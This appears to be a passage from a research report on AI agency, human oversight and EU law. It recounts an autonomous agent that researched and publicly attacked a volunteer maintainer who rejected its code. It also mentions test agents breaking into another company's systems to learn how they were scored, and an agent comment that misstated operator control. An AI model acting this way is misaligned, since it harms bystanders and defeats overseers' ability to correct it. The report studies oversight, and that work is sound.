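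Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. The first question was whether a deeper law of physics could explain the constant, and the accepted answer is that nobody knows yet. Ordinary ChatGPT received 6 and 10. The altered version answered yes and received 1 from both physicists. On the next three questions, ordinary ChatGPT scored 7 or 8, and the altered version scored 0 every time. Collins and colleagues believe the public would find the wrong answers convincing because they were as fluent and detailed as the right ones.

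The altered chatbot is weak evidence about judgment because the team had ordered it to trust the papers, so the test didn't establish whether an unaltered model would have chosen to. The test does show how much an agent's reliability in dealing with strangers can depend on someone the strangers never see. The LIGO question is better evidence of missing know-how, although newer models may do better. The team also acknowledged that devising such a question took considerable expertise.

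Collins's own career complicates his position. He is not a physicist, but after 45 years among gravitational-wave scientists he has twice passed as one in tests that resemble Turing's, with a human in place of the machine. He learned largely by talking and listening. If talk is enough, a language model lacks only the talk that nobody has written down, and laboratories now record and transcribe more of their meetings every year. Collins and Thorne could reply that the people who talked still deserve the credit. That may be so, but social independence depends on what a machine trained on the transcripts could do with nobody beside it.

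### Whether agency is in the machine at all

The four conditions describe a system and its arrangements, but Timaite and Castelle doubt that we can find agency by examining a system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and that the attribution can change with the observer. In a study they cite, some people who had talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. They therefore consider it nonsensical to say that AI models have "increasing agency", because a model contains no quantity of agency that could increase.

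Timaite and Castelle adopt a scheme by the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which consists of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the agent, and that it has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle apply the scheme to six definitions of agents from the 1990s, including those of Wooldridge and Jennings and of Franklin and Graesser. All six mention some kind of flexibility, but only Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, in the form of obligations to others.

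The same person may walk down a road, drive down it, or sit behind the wheel of a car that drives itself, but who is accountable for an accident changes. Timaite and Castelle suspect that this is convenient for AI companies. If the public comes to regard a model as an agent, some of the blame for what it does may move from the company to the model.

Their argument is strongest against the condition about acting in one's own name, because however an agent signs its letters, the venue's manager decides whether he is dealing with the agent or with the firm behind it. The argument is weaker against the other conditions. Whether software can make a payment without approval depends on its permissions, not on whether anyone calls it an agent. Autonomy in Castelfranchi's sense is a relation, but a relation can hold whether or not anyone attributes it, as when one brother is taller than another.

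Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, defend nearly the opposite view, that some AI systems are social agents, though they differ from adult humans. They argue against what they call the threshold account, which sets conditions that a thing must meet to count as an agent. The philosopher Kenneth Himma, for example, holds that agency presupposes consciousness, and by that standard a chatbot never acts. Symons and Abumusab reply that such thresholds fit infants and dolphins badly and make practical questions harder to answer.

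If a Tesla has an accident while its autopilot is on, we need to know which decisions the software made before we can divide the blame between the driver and the developers. Symons and Abumusab argue that we can describe these decisions without treating the car as morally responsible. They also distinguish kinds of agency. A self-driving car may handle a motorway well but have almost no social agency. Human drivers know what people in their city expect of them, but the car may not. In a narrow street in Lisbon, people may expect a driver to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, while people in San Francisco might be alarmed.

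The two sides disagree most sharply over how far to trust people's impressions. Symons and Abumusab point out that chatbots already deceive some users into thinking they are talking to a person, and that companies have a commercial reason to improve the deception. If agency were simply whatever people attribute, the deceived user could not be mistaken. Timaite and Castelle could answer that settled social and legal practice counts for more than one person's impression. But a court or a profession would still need grounds for treating one system as an agent and not another, and would have to look at what each system did. Symons and Abumusab's approach is more useful for describing a case. There is a separate and real danger that a description of the machine will then let its owner escape blame.

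### The conditions applied

Two of the systems in this table are examples from Symons and Abumusab. Google planned to have its program Duet attend video meetings in a user's place, present the user's main points and take notes. CarynAI was a chatbot that imitated the influencer Caryn Marjorie and offered customers romantic companionship at a dollar a minute. It had about 1,000 customers in May 2023.

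| System | Starts exchanges | Own name | Persists, with accounts or resources | Acts without approval | Whose goal, and on whom it depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | No | No | Keeps its rules, but has no resources | No | The physician's, who supplies the facts and prescribes |
| MiDAS | Yes, by sending questionnaires | No, the agency's | Yes, within the agency | Yes, until 2015 | The agency's, which could switch it off |
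| Duet | No, joins a meeting that people arranged | No, the user's | Hardly | Yes, during the meeting | The user's, and colleagues must put up with it |
| CarynAI | Mostly answers | Partly, as a version of Marjorie | Yes, customers return to it | Yes | Marjorie's, with customers' money |
| Workshop agent | Yes | Partly, on behalf of the firm | Until the workshop is over | Yes | The owner's, with the owner's money |

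Four of the five agents act without a person approving each act, but none fully meets every condition. Most often the agent lacks its own name, which is understandable, since a business usually wants customers to know they are dealing with the business. Symons and Abumusab also ask what would happen to meetings if everyone sent a proxy. Each proxy would depend on its user for something to say, and there might be nobody present to persuade.

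### The attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent that met all four conditions, or came very close, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its work. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. He describes what happened in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

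AI programs had been flooding projects like matplotlib with poor contributions, and matplotlib's maintainers had begun to require that a person who understood the code take part in each contribution. Shambaugh had found a way to make part of the library slightly faster. He left the change for new programmers to make as an exercise, although he says describing and measuring the improvement took him longer than making it would have.

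An AI agent submitted the change from an account named MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an agent on their own computer and leave it to work. Shambaugh closed the submission, saying the exercise was for human contributors.

The agent then searched his past contributions and looked up personal information about him online. It published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". Some of the details were made up. The agent also commented "Judge the code, not the coder" under the rejected submission, with a link to the article (Willison, 2026).

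*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second article on the agent's blog, reviewed the episode as if it were a completed project. It complained that matplotlib had accepted a 25 per cent improvement from Shambaugh and refused a 36 per cent one from an AI. Its lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and its next steps included a possible appeal to the other maintainers. The agent later apologised, but left the original article online and went on submitting code to other projects.

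Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly where people had followed a link to the agent's article rather than his. The technology magazine Ars Technica then reported the story with AI-invented quotations attributed to him. The magazine withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. The maintainers decided that the improvement varied too much between machines to be worth having, and they would not have accepted it from a person either.

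### Who was behind it

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator had told it to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also told to keep a blog, and to set its own reminders to look for new projects and reply to comments.

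The operator supervised the agent mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md, which describes their personality in ordinary English and which they may edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to take revenge, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was. The operator did not know when the line about not backing down was added.

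Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75 per cent. He gives 20 per cent to an operator who ordered or approved it and 5 per cent to a person pretending to be an AI. His reasons for the 75 per cent figure include the speed of the research and writing, the difference in style between the agent's articles and the operator's misspelt statement, and the apology, which would be odd for a troll. But he notes that nobody can verify an anonymous operator's story, that no complete log is available, and that the operator could have sent a message at any time.

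Shambaugh also analysed the account's public activity and found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. He treats this as good evidence that the agent acted autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person did the work by hand, but it is weak evidence about whether somebody sent a single instruction in the eighth hour. Judging whether anyone directed the attack depends heavily on whether the operator was telling the truth, so the 75 per cent figure is best read as the considered opinion of the person who investigated most closely.

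### Whose goal it was

If the operator's account is accurate, the agent meets all four conditions. It opened the exchange with matplotlib, it used its own name, it had lasting accounts and a blog, and nobody approved the article. The operator had told it in general terms to do most of these things, but an employer gives a salesman the same kind of instructions.

The operator gave the agent the goal of improving scientific software. The attack looks like a means to that goal, a way of shaming a maintainer into accepting the code. If so, the agent had only executive autonomy. Shambaugh's account leaves open the possibility that the agent added some of the combative lines to its own file, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another. In that case no person chose the aims in those lines, but they would still be a poor example of motivational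 autonomy, because the agent had taken on the operator's task without needing a reason of its own.

A larger incident in July 2026 fits the same pattern. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, they apparently did so to find out how the test's scoring worked.

MJ Rathbun depended on its operator for a computer and access to models, and on the companies that supplied some of those models. It depended on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, for its accounts, and on the maintainers of matplotlib, who alone could accept its change. Independence from its operator gave it no power over them, and it tried to overcome this lack of power with the article.

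The agent's accounts persisted, but it had little to lose by damaging its name. Shambaugh points out that an operator can edit, copy or abandon such an agent, so the fear of a bad reputation, which restrains most people, does not restrain it. For six days the name people could blame was MJ Rathbun's, which is close to what Timaite and Castelle feared.

The operator could have required approval for each article, taken away the agent's access to the blog or switched the agent off. Yet a comment from the agent's account argued that the operator bore less responsibility, based on the false claim that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

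## What human supervision requires and how often it works

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun could have stopped it from publishing an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, but by their own account did not read the article beforehand. Human supervision, which legal texts call human oversight, is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop a system, and an off-switch provides only the last of these.

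### Approving, watching and setting limits

One way to supervise a system is to approve each action before it happens. A physician did this by reading MYCIN's recommendation before writing a prescription, and a user does it by clicking "yes" before a coding agent deletes a file.

A supervisor can also let the system act, watch it and step in when something goes wrong, like the driver of a car that steers itself. This takes less effort per action, but the person has to notice the problem before it causes harm, or while someone can still undo the harm. This approach therefore suits an agent that edits a copy of a program better than one that makes payments.

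Limits set in advance, such as a budget or a permission list, work even when nobody is watching, but they cover only problems that somebody foresaw. For example, the workshop agent's fixed budget would not have stopped it from booking the wrong month.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines all three methods, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of agents in use. By default, it can read files but has to ask before it edits one or runs a command. The user can pause or stop it at any time. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. If the user turns on automatic approval, Claude Code no longer asks first, but the other two protections remain.

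An agent may act without the user's approval even when its settings appear to require it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", it created an e-mail draft after a language model acting as an automatic reviewer cleared the action without notifying the user. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the study found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. An unsent draft does little harm, but users who wrongly believe that they approve every action have less reason to watch closely.

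### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when supervision actually reduces risk, which they take to be its main purpose. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
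- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Lassiter and Bent describe an arrangement in which a person can only read an agent's activity log. That person does not meet the condition of causal power. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a reviewer whose objections the organisation ignores by default. If a program recommends applicants to a university, a person who can disregard the recommendation may have enough power, even without control over the program itself.

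Epistemic access does not have to be perfect either. A physician who approves an agent's drug order needs the patient's allergies and laboratory results, but not an explanation of the model's weights. MYCIN's explanations gave physicians some of this access.

Self-control includes the ability to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Telling this person to concentrate would not help much, because the job itself causes the problem.

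Sterz and colleagues do not include competence or time in their list of conditions. They regard competence as something that helps a person meet the conditions. For example, a physician who knows a disease well is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis. They treat time pressure as an obstacle because a person with only a few seconds cannot learn enough. If the chance to override disappears in a split second, the person also loses causal power. In practice it makes sense to list competence and time separately, because an organisation can test a supervisor's skill and count the minutes available, whereas epistemic access is hard to measure directly.

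A supervisor's motives can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates to interviews. If the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. Accountability can have mixed effects. People who must explain their decisions may pay more attention, but if they have to file a report every time they override the system, they may stop overriding it.

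On this account, a person who has power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If they also have fitting intentions, they are effective. A supervisor who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent an accident was therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal definition.

The definition is deliberately written without specifying how much power or knowledge is enough, since a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of supervision. This makes it widely applicable, but a hospital would need experiments to determine whether 30 seconds per prescription is enough.

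Later work pays more attention to motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) combines the four conditions with research on job satisfaction and findings from design workshops. It offers practical guidance for interface designers and suggests that supervisors who find their work meaningful are more likely to want to do it well. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or bad intentions from supervising badly. Workshops are a good way to learn what would motivate supervisors, but they cannot show that motivated supervisors catch more errors.

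### When people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should lead one to reject it. It can make a person follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely when a system usually works well, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

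According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate of the effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

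| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A strength of the study is that it compared the same readers under both conditions. However, the AI product did not exist, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A product that made fewer errors would mislead radiologists less often, but they would probably trust it more, so it is hard to know whether the study overstates or understates how often radiologists would be misled.

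Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians marked the reasoning without knowing who had received the errors.

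The physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

The 14 points probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted the model, so some may never have seen the errors. But the patients were fictitious, and half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, which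 is a high error rate. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

People can also fail in the opposite way, by not using good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A supervisor therefore has to tell good output from bad, because one who distrusts everything is not much use either.

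The difficulty of supervision depends partly on how easily a person can check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to the machine when its answers are harder to confirm independently. It adds that explaining the output does not consistently help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation.

Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians adopted a chatbot's assessments of their patients. The researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and did little better than guessing. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly with and without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does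 not show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment because, unlike in the Pakistani trial, the researchers did not insert errors.

### Green's case against relying on supervision

If people often fail to catch errors, a rule that requires a person to check may do more harm than good. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

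Green argues that all three approaches assume people can supervise programs well, though most of the evidence suggests they can't. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around by having a clerk approve the results without reviewing them. Letting people override a program often makes decisions worse. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that require meaningful human input do not define "meaningful", and the measures they suggest, such as explanations, have worked poorly in experiments.

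He then argues that because the policy promises that a person will catch the errors, officials and the public feel safe adopting a system they would otherwise have rejected. The supervision gives legitimacy to a bad system without making it better. When the system causes harm, its sellers and the officials who bought it can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

Green's main example is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit because of a false match by a facial recognition program. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the program had not failed. The chief had acknowledged the program was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a program into use.

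He also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the program did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. But judges have no reason to consult a program that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

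As Green points out, the argument about blame holds even where supervision works, because the supervisor did not choose the system. The evidence that people cannot supervise is more mixed. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors. Many of his other examples are predictions about what someone will do, which nobody can check when making the decision. A supervisor has a better chance of catching errors in a computer program that can be tested.

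Green proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned supervision works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. He prefers this rule to handing government decisions over to machines. Under it, Michigan would have had to test how well its staff caught MiDAS's errors before accusing anyone of fraud.

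### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden produced the kind of evidence Green asks for, because it tested a learned system and its human supervisors together. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI-supported readings, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the system also highlighted suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram and judged whether the woman needed further examination.

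According to The ASCO Post, AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and increased cancer detection by 29 per cent, without more false positives. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not always better. The main measure in the final results was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

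Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published those results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rate as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases against 93. The difference is the 12 per cent in AusDoc's headline, but the trial's conclusion was only that AI support was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

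MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with this system can replace two for most mammograms. It is weaker evidence that radiologists catch the system's mistakes, because it measured how they and the system performed together and did not insert errors for them to find. It is also a single trial in one country, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* notes that no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening has reported results. Still, the arrangement has sensible features that many others lack: the radiologists were specialists, they could see the image itself, and the system directed extra human attention to the riskiest cases.

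### How users supervise a coding agent

People who supervise agents face a stream of small decisions instead of one image at a time. The largest dataset on how they handle this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company was measuring its own product, used its own model to classify much of the data, and benefits if customers let agents do more.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

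These figures may mean that users come to approve actions out of habit. Another post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accept 93 per cent of approval prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If users were already approving actions out of habit, switching to automatic approval would change little. But the high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because careful users would accept just as many prompts if 93 per cent of the proposed actions were fine.

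Anthropic prefers a different explanation, that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and intervening when it matters. Interruptions nearly double with experience, from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, which supports this to some extent. But The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and about 91 per cent of their turns still pass without an interruption.

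Many interruptions in Anthropic's sample had little to do with preventing harm. In 32 per cent of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving actions by hand. It reports automatic approval and interruptions separately, so some of the extra interruptions could come from users who still approve by hand. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

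Both explanations are probably true of some users. Deciding between them would require knowing how many harmful actions each group let through, which approval and interruption rates do not measure. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review it before release. It still advises governments not to require approval of every action, since this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The advice suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but the amount of checking that such a requirement would involve gives it some support.

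### How much one person can check

The time that careful approval takes depends on three quantities:

hours of checking per hour of work = agents × actions per hour × seconds per check ÷ 3,600

Physicians with a language model in the 2024 trial spent an average of 519 seconds on a whole case, which is a rough figure for a single medical consultation and should be more than enough time to check one recommendation. To keep the calculation for a coding agent simple, suppose that it takes one action every 30 seconds and that a careful check also takes 30 seconds.

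| Work | Checks per hour | Seconds per check | Checking time per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultation | 1 | 519 | About 9 minutes |
| One agent | 120 | 30 | 1 hour |
| Ten agents | 1,200 | 30 | 10 hours |

If an agent acts every 30 seconds and each action takes 30 seconds to check, one agent takes up all of its supervisor's time. A person who tried to approve every action of ten such agents would have three seconds for each, with no breaks, which is barely enough to read a command. If a check took 10 seconds, one person could supervise three agents, but if it took two minutes, a single agent would need four people.

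However, most actions do not need a careful check. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions in its wider data from business customers are irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, ten agents would take about ten irreversible actions an hour. A supervisor could spend two minutes on each and still have about 40 minutes left, provided that something reliably picked out those ten actions from the other 1,190.

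A written list can identify some actions that need human review, such as all payments, and a learned program can look for others. Anthropic tested a learned filter on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The filter missed 17 per cent, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says the filter should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

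If the supervisor sees only the actions the filter flags, nobody will notice what the filter misses until the harm appears. Checking a random sample of the remaining actions would give the supervisor some idea of how often the filter misses something. For ten agents, checking one in every 100 actions would add 12 checks, or six minutes of work, an hour.

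## How the law classifies rule-based tools and AI agents

How much a person checks a system can also affect which laws apply to it. Lawmakers can classify software in three main ways. The first is by technique, regulating a program because it learned from data or reasons from encoded knowledge. The second is by the human's role, exempting a program if a competent person decides what to do with its output. The third is by use, regulating a program that chooses antibiotics more strictly than one that chooses films.

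The European Union's AI Act defines AI by the techniques a system uses and assigns most duties according to what the system is used for. American law on medical software and European law on automated decisions depend more on the human's role.

### The seven elements of an AI system

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. The definition, in Article 3(1), has seven elements, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

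The table shows how the elements apply to MYCIN and to MiDAS, the program Michigan used to accuse benefit claimants of fraud. The entries for the two programs are this report's own interpretation.

| Element | What it means | MYCIN | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes | Yes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Produces some output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Yes, works out a treatment from typed answers | Yes, made findings without staff |
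| May adapt after deployment | Can learn while in use, but need not | No | No |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has a goal, either written into the code or evident from its behaviour | Yes, choosing a treatment | Yes, finding concealed earnings |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | Yes, chains rules together | Probably not, follows a fixed procedure |
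| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Recommendations | Decisions |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Has effects outside itself | Yes, through the physician | Yes, through wages and tax refunds |

The Act's autonomy requirement excludes very few systems. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Paragraph 18 of its guidelines says an expert system is independent enough because it can produce a recommendation by itself from what a person has entered. MYCIN would meet the requirement, although it was only at level 4 of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and never acted on its own advice.

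Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive but does not have to be, so an agent whose weights never change after release is still an AI system. The inference element therefore decides most of the difficult cases.

### Whether an expert system counts as AI

Recital 12 lists two kinds of techniques that enable inference, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The second kind infers from encoded knowledge or from a symbolic representation of the task. But the recital also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Taken literally, this exclusion could cover MYCIN, since people wrote all its rules.

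The European Commission nevertheless counts expert systems as AI in paragraph 39 of the guidelines. Its example, which is close to a description of MYCIN, is early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Developers encoded the knowledge of medical experts in these systems, which then drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

Other paragraphs are harder to reconcile with this one. Paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, experience-based methods for finding an approximate answer quickly. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves, assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible. But paragraph 39 lists "search" among the knowledge-based techniques, and minimax is a search method. Paragraph 55 contrasts self-driving cars with "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", which it describes as unable to handle so much complexity.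 The guidelines do not specify which expert systems these are.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) criticised the guidelines when the Commission first published them in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) focuses on statistical methods such as logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The guidelines exclude such methods when they serve to improve mathematical optimisation, on the grounds that they do not go beyond "basic data processing". Under recital 12, however, a system goes beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling, and ICCL argues that any one of these is enough. It also argues that the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to make decisions about people, such as whether they are eligible for public benefits.

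ICCL also objects to the reasons given for the exclusions. The guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and they exclude some simple predictors because of their performance. The Commission kept this wording in the July version. The objection about age seems right, since a method's age doesn't affect whether it infers anything. MYCIN's technique is about fifty years old, so the age criterion, if applied generally, would count against the medical expert systems that paragraph 39 includes.

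The best way to reconcile most of these passages is to look at how a program gets from its rules to its result. Experts wrote MYCIN's rules, but its inference engine selected and combined them, and could reach a conclusion about a set of findings that no expert had considered. In MiDAS, people had laid down the whole sequence of steps, from averaging the earnings to entering a finding. On this reading, recital 12 excludes programs like MiDAS, in which the written rules are the operations to carry out. The "non-AI" expert systems of paragraph 55 would be products that are called expert systems but only follow a flow chart or look up answers in a table.

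Under this reading, the recital's mention of knowledge-based approaches still has a purpose. It would have little if human-written rules were enough to exclude a system. However, the reading does not explain how the chess program is classified, since that program also arrives at moves that nobody wrote down.

A small change to a program could therefore change whether the law treats it as AI. Suppose a small expert system gives advice based on ten yes-or-no findings. These have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so a programmer could run the system on all of them and store the answers in a table. The table would give every patient the same advice as the expert system, but it would probably no longer count as AI.

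A more serious problem is that the definition probably leaves out MiDAS and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated debts from averaged income. These two programs harmed many thousands of people, whereas MYCIN, which the definition covers, could only advise a physician. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, and their examples of it include software that calculates a population average from a survey. They classify a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions as AI.

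### Duties that depend on use

Meeting the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system makes little difference for most systems. The European Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The Act bans some practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and requires transparency for a limited number of others. It also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models inside many agents.

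Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use may be listed in Annex III, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk and only does something like a narrow procedural or preparatory task, so the human's role has some influence on this classification too. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

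A program like MiDAS would be used for a purpose on or close to the Annex III list, but the list applies only to programs that count as AI. An agency could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by using a program too crude to count as AI.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

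Article 14 contains the duty of human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
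- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

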